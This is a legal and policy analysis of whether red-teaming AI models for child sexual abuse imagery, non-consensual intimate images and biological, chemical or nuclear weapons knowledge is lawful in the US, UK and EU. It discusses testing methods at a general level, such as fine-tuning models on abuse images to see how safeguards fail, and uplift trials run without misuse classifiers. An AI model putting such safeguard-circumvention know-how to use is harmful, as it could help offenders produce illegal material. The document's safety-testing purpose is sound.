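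She had already explained to Mithani why she wanted a statute. The Justice Department could issue a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute testers, or the president could sign an executive order, but a later government could withdraw either. Companies could also make private agreements with the department, but she thought this would not work on a large scale.

Grok is a poor example for her argument because xAI could have discovered the problem lawfully by asking Grok to undress consenting adults in photographs. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI is much interested in a safer model. A safe harbour would be more useful to a company that already blocks obvious requests and wants to know whether a persistent offender could get round its filters.

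Some states have already acted. Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM has an exception for adversarial testing, but the exception does not protect testers from federal prosecution.

OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) asks every state for a safe harbour that covers good-faith detection, reporting, safety research and red-teaming, but not negligent or reckless conduct. It also asks federal policymakers for "clear protections" for red-teaming that involves images, in cooperation with the Justice Department. A tester would need both state and federal protection, because 45 states had their own laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025.

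OpenAI would benefit from the safe harbour it proposes, and another part of the document would make testing riskier if states adopted it without the safe harbour. The company wants states to make clear that deliberately prompting a model for CSAM is a criminal attempt even when the model refuses. One aim is to let police act against people who repeatedly test safeguards, which red-teamers also do. Two state attorneys general and the head of NCMEC wrote warm forewords to the document, but none of them mentioned the safe harbour.

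Congress has considered narrower protections. The U.S. Senate's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced that July, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write a voluntary framework for finding, removing and reporting CSAM in training data collected by automated tools. The bill would protect developers and data collectors from lawsuits over work that follows the framework, unless they acted with gross negligence, recklessness, malice or intentional misconduct. It would not protect them from criminal charges, and it covers cleaning datasets, not testing models.

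BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* says the bill would protect approved cloud companies that store CSAM for police from both lawsuits and prosecution. The Senate passed it in May 2026, and the House had received it but taken no further action, according to Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*. The bill would not protect an image test either, but the Senate's vote suggests that senators will grant criminal immunity to private companies when police choose the company and the task is narrow.

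Another bill would give companies more reason to test. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), from Senators Curtis and Schiff, would require chatbot providers to assess a product's risks to children before offering it to them. It would also forbid providers from knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that depicts CSAM.

### Objections to a safe harbour

An offender could pretend to be a tester. Congress heard a similar warning in the 1980s about a defence for material with scientific value. Requiring technical credentials would not rule this out, since Anderegg's résumé described a software engineer with a background in AI. Pfefferkorn would protect only people whom a company employs or has under contract, so that the company could confirm who was testing, when and why. This would make pretence much harder, but it would exclude academics and other independent testers, as well as anyone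 studying an open-weight model whose developer did not want the scrutiny.

Another objection is that testing could harm the children depicted. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) argues that AI-generated images have direct victims, because offenders make them of known survivors and of children who had not been abused before. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt, in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, say that the harm occurs as soon as the image exists, whereas other synthetic content does harm only when someone shares it. If they are right, a test that produces such an image does harm even if the image never leaves the laboratory.

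Lawmakers could forbid testers to name real children or upload their photographs, and could require them to delete the output quickly. Some risk would remain, because a model might still reproduce a real face from its training data. But without testing, the model may produce the same face for a member of the public, who will not delete it. The remaining risk therefore supports strict conditions on testing much better than it supports a complete ban.

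The work could also harm the people who do it. Kale and colleagues cite well-documented emotional harm to content moderators, police and data labellers, and treat the effect on red-teamers as an open question. Automated testing and blurred images would reduce exposure but not end it, because image models are particularly vulnerable to unusual prompts, which human testers are better at inventing. Pixel Envy complains that AI companies often outsource what they call red-teaming to contractors in developing countries. A safe harbour that covers contractors, as Pfefferkorn's would, could therefore push the most distressing work onto people with little power to refuse it, unless it also set conditions on their treatment.

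Some opposition is more political. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that she had encountered a feeling in Congress that big technology companies deserve punishment and that safer red-teaming would only help them. But lawmakers can give a company immunity for generating an image in a controlled study and still leave it liable for releasing a model that it knew would generate more.

The hardest objection to answer is that the substitutes may be good enough. The Technology Coalition says that legal limits restrict what testing can reveal, but that lawful tests still provide "meaningful insight" into a system's weaknesses. If component and text-only tests caught nearly every unsafe model, there would be little reason to let anyone make the images. To find out, someone would have to compare the substitutes with the real test on the same models, which no American company can lawfully do. The British testing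 defence could allow that comparison once ministers bring it into operation.

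## The first laws written to permit such testing: the United Kingdom and the European Union

In 2026 the United Kingdom and the European Union each passed a law that expressly covers testing AI models for illegal sexual images. By early December, neither law had made such testing legally safe. British ministers had gained a power to protect testers but had not visibly used it, and the EU had left the legality of the tests largely to the criminal law of its 27 member states.

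### How the British testing defence would work

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to make regulations (detailed rules that ministers write under a power in an Act) giving authorised testers a defence to certain crimes. A tester therefore needs both regulations that create the defence and an authorisation that covers her, because the Act itself provides neither.

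The authorisation must be for "technology testing activities", which can have either of two purposes. The first is to investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, for example by examining a program that offenders share. The second is to test whether a technology could create such material, whatever its maker intended, and the image test has this purpose. The definition includes activities "in connection with" a test, so it should cover storing the output and having a second person check it.

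"Prohibited material" means anything that could give rise to an offence listed in section 112. The table matches the steps of an image test to the English offences they could involve. (A pseudo-photograph is a computer-made image that looks like a photograph.)

| Step in the test | Offence it could involve | On the section 112 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a file of prompts that work | Possessing a "paedophile manual", which will include advice on creating CSAM | Yes |
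| Generating an image | Making an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child | Yes |
| Storing it | Possessing such an image, or a non-photographic one such as a cartoon | Yes |
| Sending it to a colleague | Distributing an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child | Yes |
| Fine-tuning a model on abuse images | Making or adapting an image generator for CSAM | Yes |
| Undressing a real adult's photograph without consent | Creating, or asking someone to create, a fake intimate image | Yes |
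| Generating a realistic sexual image of an adult posing as a child under 16 | Possessing pornography of this kind | No |

The list includes making an image, the one charge that a legitimate reason does not excuse, so an authorised tester could have a defence to it.

The last row shows a gap in section 112. Three new pornography offences came into force on 6 November, according to the Ministry of Justice's guidance on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 112 lists the offence covering strangulation and suffocation, but not those covering sex between relatives and adults posing as children under 16. A tester could easily generate an image of the last kind by accident, because models do not reliably draw people of the age requested. She could argue that she had a legitimate reason, which is a defence to these offences, and ministers could add the two missing offences to the list.

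Nothing on the list concerns hacking, weapons or pathogens. Ministers can amend the list by further regulations, but the Home Office asked for that power to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images. The power would be hard to use for a network test, because the Act defines testing by reference to technology that creates prohibited material.

Ministers can also use the regulations to set conditions, to allow authorisations to be varied, suspended or withdrawn, and to charge fees to recover the government's costs. They can make it a crime to break a condition, punishable only by a fine. It is unclear whether a tester who breaks a condition would also lose her defence to the original offence. If so, storing an image on the wrong drive could expose her to prison as well as a fine.

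A tester may also have no defence for keeping the images from her tests once a minister withdraws her authorisation, because the Ministry of Justice describes possession as "a continuing act". The regulations should give her time to destroy the images or hand them to the police.

The Act provides for defences rather than exemptions, although the UK Government's memorandum on the power describes it as a way to test models "without offences being committed". Police could therefore still arrest an authorised tester, and prosecutors could charge her. Ministers could reduce that risk by requiring the prosecution to disprove the defence once she has produced her authorisation. A register that police could check before making an arrest would probably help her more.

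### The power is in force but the defence is not

Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act became law. Ministers could then make the regulations, but commencement alone did not protect any testers. Under section 252 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, both Houses of Parliament must first approve a draft. Ministers must also consult the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice about anything within those governments' powers. The Scottish Parliament had already listed the testing defence among the parts of the bill that called for its consent. With this extra consultation, one set of regulations can protect testers throughout the UK.

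No regulations, consultation or timetable were publicly known by early December, though ministers may be preparing them privately. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that in November 2025 ministers planned a group to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal images and support researchers whom the work might distress. Until the regulations exist, an organisation that runs the image test takes the same legal risk as before, even if ministers have publicly named it as a likely tester.

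### A new offence for image generators

Section 72 of the Act would make one version of the image test riskier. It makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator". The term means any "thing", including a program, a service or information in electronic form, made or adapted for creating CSAM or helping to create it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Sections 73 and 74 create similar offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

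The fact that offenders can misuse a general-purpose image model probably does not make it a CSA image-generator, since its developer made it for other uses. But a copy fine-tuned on abuse images almost certainly is one. A tester who fine-tunes a model this way to find out how easily offenders could do the same has therefore adapted it for the forbidden use, even though she wants to stop them.

The offence has its own defences, but most of them do not suit testers. One protects people who received a generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Another protects people who neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Besides the defence for Ofcom staff, others cover the security services and anyone acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

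A developer could argue that safety testing prevents crime, but relying on this argument before a court has accepted it would be risky. Even if it succeeded, it would excuse only the generator offence, and the tester would need a separate defence for any images the model produced.

Ministers had not set a start date for section 72 by 25 August 2026. If they bring the new offence into force before they make the testing regulations, anyone who fine-tunes a model as part of a test will face an additional charge without the testing defence. The defence can be ready when the offence begins if they make the regulations first, because the offence is already on the section 112 list.

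### When the company is guilty too

Section 250, which also came into force on 29 June, makes it easier to convict companies. If a senior manager commits any offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the company commits it too. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to run them. A head of safety might qualify, but a junior red-teamer would not.

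The law firm O'Melveny warned that under section 250, a company cannot defend itself by showing that it had procedures designed to prevent the offence. If the head of safety in a London office takes part in an unauthorised image test, prosecutors could charge both her and her employer. Company lawyers therefore have another reason to forbid the test. The regulations also need to settle whether a company's authorisation covers its employees and contractors, because if the defence protected only the company, the people who run the tests could still be prosecuted.

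### The government's reasons

The Home Office argued in the memorandum, dated 12 November 2025, that without lawful tests companies could not tell when safeguards failed or check that a repair had worked. The bill already contained a testing power, but only for investigating CSA image-generators. The new clauses extended it to ordinary AI models, and to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

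Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who took the bill through the House of Lords, notified the opposition peer Lord Davies of the changes the same day (Hanson, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). When he introduced the amendments in the Lords on 27 November, he called them "vital in safeguarding the public" from some of the gravest digital harms (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

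The UK government's announcement cited figures from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds and removes CSAM online. The IWF's reports of AI-generated material had risen from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025. The increase is good evidence that the problem is growing, but it does not show how much of the material better testing would prevent. Offenders can fine-tune open-weight models after release, and testing before release will not stop all of them.

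The Home Office gave two reasons for leaving the details to regulations. AI changes quickly, so the conditions for safe testing will have to change as well, and ministers need to be able to add new testers promptly.

### Too much discretion and no duty to test

Parliament will vote on the regulations but not on who receives an authorisation. The Home Office considers that choice "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". Sections 111 and 112 contain no criteria for choosing testers, no deadline for deciding on an application, no right of appeal and no duty to publish the names of those chosen. Ministers could include all of these in the regulations but do not have to. Without them, a minister could authorise the largest developers and reject applications from their critics.

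The government named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) as possible testers. The IWF's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) supported the proposal. The charity stands to gain a new role, but it also has long experience of handling such images. The memorandum confirms that ministers could also authorise civil servants in any department, which would allow AISI to run the test.

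A short list of known organisations is easier to supervise than a general right to test, and makes it harder for an offender to pose as a researcher. These are reasonable arguments for wide discretion, but they justify only strict vetting, and a minister can vet applicants strictly while publishing the criteria and giving reasons for refusals.

The other main criticism is that testing is voluntary. Rani Govender of the children's charity NSPCC welcomed the reform but wanted testing to be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*. Her objection is strong. The company with the most reason to test may be the least willing to apply, since a bad result would prove that it knew its model was unsafe.

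Ministers could also impose a duty through section 248 of the Act, which allows them to extend duties under the Online Safety Act, the UK's main law on harmful internet content, to AI services that can generate illegal material. They must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026, unless they have already laid draft regulations before it. The testing defence has no such deadline. If ministers required companies to run the image test before the defence existed, companies would have to choose between breaching the duty and risking prosecution.

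### The EU ban and its exception for red-teaming

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead prohibits unsafe products. It amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 December 2026 the amended Act has banned AI systems that generate CSAM, and systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent.

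A company that puts a system on the market breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to generate such material. It also breaks the ban if users could foreseeably and repeatedly get the system to do so without significant technical modification, and the company has not installed reasonable and adequate safeguards. A person or organisation using a system breaks the ban only if they use it for the purpose of generating the material.

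Unlike British law, EU law gives companies a reason to test their models. According to recital 12 of the Regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of producing the material. A company can hardly demonstrate this without testing. Companies that break the AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

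The ban on CSAM systems has an exception where "a 'without right' defence applies under national law". The term "without right" comes from the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which member states carry out through their own legislation. The directive requires them to punish people who produce or possess CSAM "without right", which leaves them free to excuse people who have a proper reason. Its preamble gives medical and scientific purposes as examples.

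Recital 13 of the new Regulation adds red-teaming to the examples. Legislators wrote that the exception includes "legitimate use" of a system in red-teaming and evaluation to check whether the system complies with the ban. This is the EU's clearest statement in favour of the image test, but it protects testers less than it appears to.

### Why recital 13 is weak protection

A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble to an EU law that explains the reasons for the law. Courts use recitals to interpret the law's rules, but recitals are not rules. The binding text of the exception refers only to a defence under national law and does not mention red-teaming. A tester could cite recital 13 to show that the AI Act does not forbid her work, but the recital would not give her a defence that her country's criminal code lacks.

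Recital 15 confirms that prosecutors can still bring charges under other laws, so a tester could comply fully with the AI Act and still go to prison for making the images.

National laws also differ. The 2011 directive lets member states excuse scientific work but does not require them to. Germany's criminal code, for example, exempts people who obtain or possess CSAM solely to carry out official or professional duties, but the exemption does not mention producing it. A company would need legal advice in each country where its testers work, and the advice might depend on whether they generate images or only review them.

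Recital 13 does not address intimate images of adults, and the ban on those images has no "without right" exception. A red-teamer who asks a model to undress a real woman in a photograph without her consent could argue that the purpose was to measure the safeguards, not to generate the picture. A regulator could reply that the red-teamer asked for the picture deliberately, and that recital 12 lists people who circumvent safeguards among those the ban covers.

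A tester can usually avoid this problem by using photographs of volunteers who have given explicit consent. That method would not show whether a model can produce fake nudes of a particular celebrity from its training data, unless the celebrity agreed to take part.

The AI Act generally does not apply to testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A developer that tests in its own laboratory before release therefore has little need for recital 13. It still needs a defence in criminal law, which recital 13 cannot provide.

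### The revised child abuse directive

The best place for a binding EU exception would be the law that sets out what member states must criminalise. The European Commission proposed a replacement for the 2011 directive in February 2024. Its draft kept the phrase "without right", so member states would still have decided how much to protect testers.

In June 2025 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position that would also criminalise AI systems designed or adapted primarily for child sexual abuse offences. Like the British offence in section 72, such an offence would increase the legal risk for anyone who fine-tunes a model as part of a test, and so strengthen the case for an express exception.

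The AI regulation that the EU passed in July 2026 still used the 2011 directive to define CSAM and to explain "without right". Member states normally have years to put a new directive into national law, so for now a tester has to rely on the defences those states adopted under the old one.

### A university laboratory testing an open-weight model

Suppose a university laboratory downloads an open-weight image model, prompts it for CSAM, and then fine-tunes a copy on abuse images to see how quickly the safeguards fail.

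In England, the researchers would risk prosecution as soon as the model produced an illegal image. If they used real abuse images for the fine-tuning, they would also risk a possession charge. They could plead that they were working to prevent crime, but their careers would then depend on a narrow defence meant mainly for other situations.

Once the regulations exist, the laboratory could apply for authorisation, because section 111 refers to "persons" and does not exclude universities. It would not need the model developer's agreement unless ministers made that a condition. This is an advantage over a defence limited to the developer's employees and contractors. The laboratory might still find the fees too high or the security conditions too demanding. It should also ask in advance what it may publish, since printing the successful prompts in a journal goes well beyond testing.

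In the EU, the fine-tuning causes a further difficulty. Recital 13 covers red-teaming that assesses a system's compliance with the ban. But unless a system is intended to produce the material, the ban concerns what it can do without significant technical modification. Fine-tuning a model on abuse images is arguably such a modification, so the experiment may not show whether the system complies. The researchers could describe the first half of their study as a compliance test but would have trouble describing the second half that way, even though it is closer to what offenders do. For both halves, national criminal law would determine whether they had committed an offence.

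### A US developer testing for both markets

Suppose a company in California wants to sell an image model in the UK and the EU, and wants proof that its safeguards work. Even with British authorisation, it could not lawfully run the image test in the United States, so it would have to carry out every part of the test abroad.

After ministers make the regulations, an AI company with staff in California and London could ask them to authorise its London office. The model would have to run on servers in the UK, since a request sent from London to a data centre in Oregon would produce the image in Oregon. Employees in California could not open the results remotely, because they might then receive or possess images that are illegal under US law. The London team could send them failure rates and written findings, but no pictures.

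Section 250 also applies to companies registered abroad. If a senior manager committed part of an offence in London, the American company could be guilty as well. A test conducted entirely in California would usually fall outside the section, because it excludes conduct wholly abroad that would not be an offence if the company itself had done it. The image-generator offence will reach further once it is in force, because it will apply to UK nationals and UK-registered companies wherever they act. A British engineer who fine-tuned the model in San Francisco could then commit a crime under English law as well as American law.

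To satisfy EU regulators, the company could either test in a member state whose criminal law clearly protects the work, if it can find one, or test in Britain and give the regulators the statistics. The second option is possible because the Regulation does not specify where a company must gather its evidence. It looks more practical, but it depends on regulations that British ministers have not yet made, and the EU ban already applies. Until ministers make those regulations, the company will have to rely on substitutes such as text-only tests and argue that these are enough to show its safeguards are adequate.

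## Weapons knowledge and materials: biological, chemical and nuclear tests

American law is much more lenient towards weapons-related tests than towards the image test. Most of the relevant crimes require a violent or hostile purpose, so a tester who asks a model about pathogens or toxic chemicals for research usually commits no offence. The main legal dangers involve nuclear secrets and listed pathogens. A tester can break the law by passing on nuclear secrets even if she worked them out from public sources, and nobody may hold listed pathogens without registration.

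A weapons-related test can involve information (a model's answer), materials (a virus in a freezer) and acts (growing that virus), but most tests involve only information.

### Weapons information

Section 842(p) of the US criminal code covers instructions for making or using explosives and weapons of mass destruction, including biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. According to govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a person who teaches or distributes such information commits a crime only if she intends it to help someone commit a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient plans to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

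Congress took years to agree on this wording. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), within hours of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. The Senate voted for a ban that year, but it took three Congresses to pass one, partly because the First Amendment protects even speech that advocates crime unless it is likely to incite imminent lawbreaking.

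The prosecution must prove intent or knowledge, which protects almost all testers. A researcher who publishes a model's answers does not commit this offence just because some unknown reader might misuse them. The risk is slightly greater in an uplift study, because its staff deal with specific volunteers. If a volunteer revealed that he was planning an attack and the staff kept teaching him, they could be guilty.

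Nuclear weapons information is riskier. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design or manufacture of nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment it exists, whoever creates it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine. The main offence applies to anyone who has such data "lawfully or unlawfully", in the words of Counsel Stack's *Communication of Restricted Data*. A person who passes it on with reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to ten years in prison, according to FindLaw's *Communication of Restricted Data*.

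A neighbouring section, available on FindLaw, is stricter for government employees, contractors and licensees. They commit an offence if they knowingly give Restricted Data to anyone not authorised to receive it, even if they expect no harm.

Lawyers disagree about how far the doctrine reaches, and AI makes the question harder. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it only combines public sources. They suggest that an open model's weights could themselves be Restricted Data, because filtering what such a model reveals is extremely difficult, while for a closed model only the outputs might count.

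Their main precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an account of the hydrogen bomb. The writer Howard Morland had pieced it together from interviews and public material. The government argued that the danger lay in explaining certain concepts together for the first time, which a language model might also do. The judge seemed to infer from the danger of the information itself that the magazine had "reason to believe" publication would cause harm. By that reasoning, a company that had publicly warned about its model's nuclear abilities would find it hard to plead ignorance.

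Zhang and Henderson see "a high chance" of liability for such outputs, which seems too confident. The ruling was preliminary and does not bind other courts. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper had printed similar material, so no appeal court ruled on the doctrine. It is also unsettled whether a company "communicates" whatever its model writes in reply to a stranger. Some of the official guidance on what counts as Restricted Data is classified, so a tester may be unable to tell whether an answer is secret, and she could break the law by asking the wrong expert.

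Export controls apply to technical information as well as goods. In the United States, the Commerce Department controls technology with both civil and military uses, the State Department controls technical data about weapons, and the Energy Department controls assistance to foreign nuclear programmes. Giving controlled information to a foreign colleague in the United States can count as an export, known as a "deemed export", although this rule generally does not apply if the colleague is a permanent resident.

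Published information is largely outside export controls, as is much university research intended for publication. Most of the biology and chemistry a model is likely to repeat falls into these categories, but a company's private test transcripts may contain unpublished details. The company can apply for an export licence or limit who reads the riskiest transcripts.

The United Kingdom has a broader offence. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* (2000) forbids people to collect or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view it online. Prosecutors do not have to prove a terrorist purpose, and the maximum sentence is 15 years. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, limited the offence to information that by its nature gives terrorists practical help, so an ordinary virology textbook would not be covered.

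A person with a "reasonable excuse" has a defence, and the Act gives academic research and journalism as examples. Section 58 requires the defendant to "prove" the excuse, but under section 118 she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

A transcript that is lawful in Boston may therefore need an excuse in London. University researchers can prepare one in advance. The University of Edinburgh's *Counter terrorism and security* strongly advises anyone who needs terrorism-related material to get ethics approval first and keep the material in the university's secure storage. An AI company's employee cannot be sure that her work counts as academic research. But the Act's examples of valid excuses are not a complete list, and finding out whether a product would help terrorists seems a good excuse.

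### Weapons materials and acts

Section 175 of the US criminal code makes it a crime to develop, produce or possess a biological agent or toxin "for use as a weapon", with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The definition of that phrase excludes "bona fide research" and other peaceful purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes this as an exemption, so a researcher with a peaceful purpose does not have to rely on a defence.

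In 2001 Congress added an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, that does not require a weapons purpose. According to the text on govinfo, it covers anyone who knowingly possesses an agent of a type or in a quantity that research or another peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify. A tester who kept far more of a toxin than her experiment needed could be guilty even if she meant no harm.

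The chemical weapons law, section 229, has a similar structure. A toxic chemical is not a "chemical weapon" if its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity suited to that purpose. Justia's *1999 US Code* (1999) lists peaceful research and protection against toxic chemicals among the permitted purposes. According to govinfo, violations carry a prison term of any length, or life imprisonment or death if the crime kills someone.

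Researchers with a peaceful purpose still need other permissions. They commit a crime if they knowingly possess a select agent without the required registration. Smallpox has its own law, with a minimum sentence of 25 years and no general exception for research. Only people working for the US health secretary, or with the secretary's authority, may handle the virus.

British law permits work with biological agents and toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, under the Biological Weapons Act 1974 and the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. Laboratories must notify the Home Office before they keep or use listed pathogens.

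### From exam questions to a listed pathogen

The table grades four tests from the safest to the most dangerous in law.

| Test | United States | United Kingdom | What could make it unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on virology | Lawful | Lawful | Very little |
| Expert review of a model's written answers | Usually lawful for biology and chemistry; uncertain for nuclear weapons | Lawful with a reasonable excuse, if the answers would help a terrorist | Passing on Restricted Data or export-controlled details |
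| Laboratory test with harmless stand-ins | Lawful under ordinary laboratory rules | Lawful under ordinary laboratory rules | Replacing the stand-in with a restricted material |
| Making a listed pathogen | A crime without registration | A crime without notification | Missing permission, or a quantity that the research does not justify |

Multiple-choice questions can be informative, and they are safe because the tester can score a model without asking it for instructions. But a tester who relied only on short questions could misjudge how much a model helps with longer work. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, novices did much better overall with AI models. On one benchmark that tested virology at greater length, however, novices with AI scored 0.53 and those without scored 0.58, a difference too small to be meaningful.

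Expert review raises harder legal questions because a specialist who explains exactly where a model's answer went wrong may produce better instructions than the model did. An American biologist who does this with no criminal purpose does not commit an offence under section 842(p). A nuclear physicist's corrections could be Restricted Data, and in Britain the marked-up answer could come under section 58. Evaluators can reduce the risk by asking experts for scores instead of corrections and by keeping the answers on a secure system.

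Testing an AI model in a laboratory is not in itself unlawful. Growing a harmless virus is ordinary biology, even if the model gives the instructions. If the test uses a listed pathogen, however, the organisers need registration and everyone with access needs federal security approval. The organisers of an uplift study would therefore have to get dozens of novices vetted before giving them access to the pathogen.

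Even with registration, lawyers could disagree about whether making a dangerous pathogen to test an AI model is "bona fide research". The tester could argue that section 175 does not require the research to be about the pathogen. A prosecutor could reply that the experiment was not "reasonably justified" if the tester could have learned the same thing from a harmless virus. The tester probably has the better argument about purpose, but the prosecutor's point about justification is a good reason to use a harmless substitute wherever one is adequate.

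### How the largest laboratory trial stayed within the law

Hong and colleagues ran their 2025 trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They did not need a safe harbour, because no law forbade using the harmless virus or carrying out the tasks. An outside ethics board approved the plan. The volunteers gave written consent, completed safety training and worked in a laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second lowest of four levels.

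An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security also assessed the risks of publishing the study and authorised publication. Two funders each had a representative on the board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, so the industry had some influence over a study of its own products. To limit bias, the organisers registered their plan in advance and had an independent statistician assign the volunteers to groups. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

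Volunteers in the AI group used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the classifiers that normally screen for misuse, so the trial could measure how much the models helped when unfiltered.

The trial found no detectable difference between the groups, but only nine people finished the core tasks, so it could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about three-quarters in the success rate to a rise of 2.6 times. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

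The individual tasks show more clearly what the models contributed. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing and maintaining cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier.

Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. They ran this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Overall, the evidence suggests that mid-2025 models helped modestly, and that a very large effect on this kind of work was unlikely.

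The models were least useful when the task required precise genetic sequences, which they often got wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

### What stand-ins cannot show

Unlike an attacker, the volunteers in the trial did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the stages into one continuous project. The organisers had also simplified some of the work. A high success rate would therefore not have shown that novices could make a dangerous virus on their own.

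In other ways the trial may have understated the danger. The volunteers could work only in four-hour sessions and were not allowed to study at home. They had four hours' training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. A determined attacker could work longer, learn to use AI better and choose a newer model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

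A stand-in also doesn't show what a model knows about a particular dangerous pathogen. Gene therapists have published a lot about the virus in this trial, so a model may give better advice about it than about a rare and restricted one. A developer may also have removed dangerous material from the training data. Testers can check some of this with written questions, but they then have to infer practical ability from written answers.

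Trained staff at a registered laboratory could narrow the gap by performing selected steps with both the stand-in and a listed pathogen. This would show whether success with one predicts success with the other, without giving novices anything dangerous. Letting novices make the pathogen would be much harder to justify than letting testers generate an illegal image, because an accident could infect people outside the laboratory. There is also less need for it, since a harmless virus is a far better substitute for a pathogen than images of blondes in glasses are for illegal images.

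### Nuclear tests with the US government

Testing a model's nuclear knowledge raises a different problem, because the correct answers may be secret. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA experts tried to get dangerous information out of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

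The arrangement works because the people who ask the questions and judge the answers are already authorised to handle nuclear secrets. Anthropic does not have to decide what is secret, and its staff do not have to see the answers.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA gave the company information it could use. After a year of testing, NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, and they used it to build a classifier. Anthropic then wrote made-up conversations (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. This arrangement protected users' privacy as well as the government's secrets.

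In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the classifier had caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful examples with no false alarms (Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) covered the launch). However, the examples were more clear-cut than real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some ordinary discussions of them.

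These figures measure how well Anthropic can detect dangerous conversations, not how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons. Anthropic's account does not give NNSA's findings on that question, and the company may not be free to publish them. Outsiders therefore have to trust the company and the agency, which is a serious drawback of testing in secret. This is probably unavoidable for nuclear weapons, because publishing convincing evidence could reveal secret information about them.

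Zhang and Henderson object on more practical grounds that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, but smaller developers need a clear procedure for getting their models tested. The Biden administration's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, from October 2024, told the Energy Department to develop rapid tests of AI models for nuclear risks, including tests that use Restricted Data. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would test the most powerful models, sometimes in secret, and developers that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

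### What government testers may hold

No public document sets out which weapons-related information and materials CAISI, the US testing centre, and AISI, its British counterpart, may hold. That depends on the general law, which limits what their staff may do.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. Its employees need the right security clearance and a work-related reason to see Restricted Data, and they fall under the stricter rule for government staff if they pass it on. They could hold dangerous pathogens only through a registered laboratory, since federal laboratories have to register too. The chemical weapons law's exception for government agencies covers only holding a weapon until it is destroyed, so a federal tester who needed a toxic chemical would rely on the same peaceful-purpose rule as a university.

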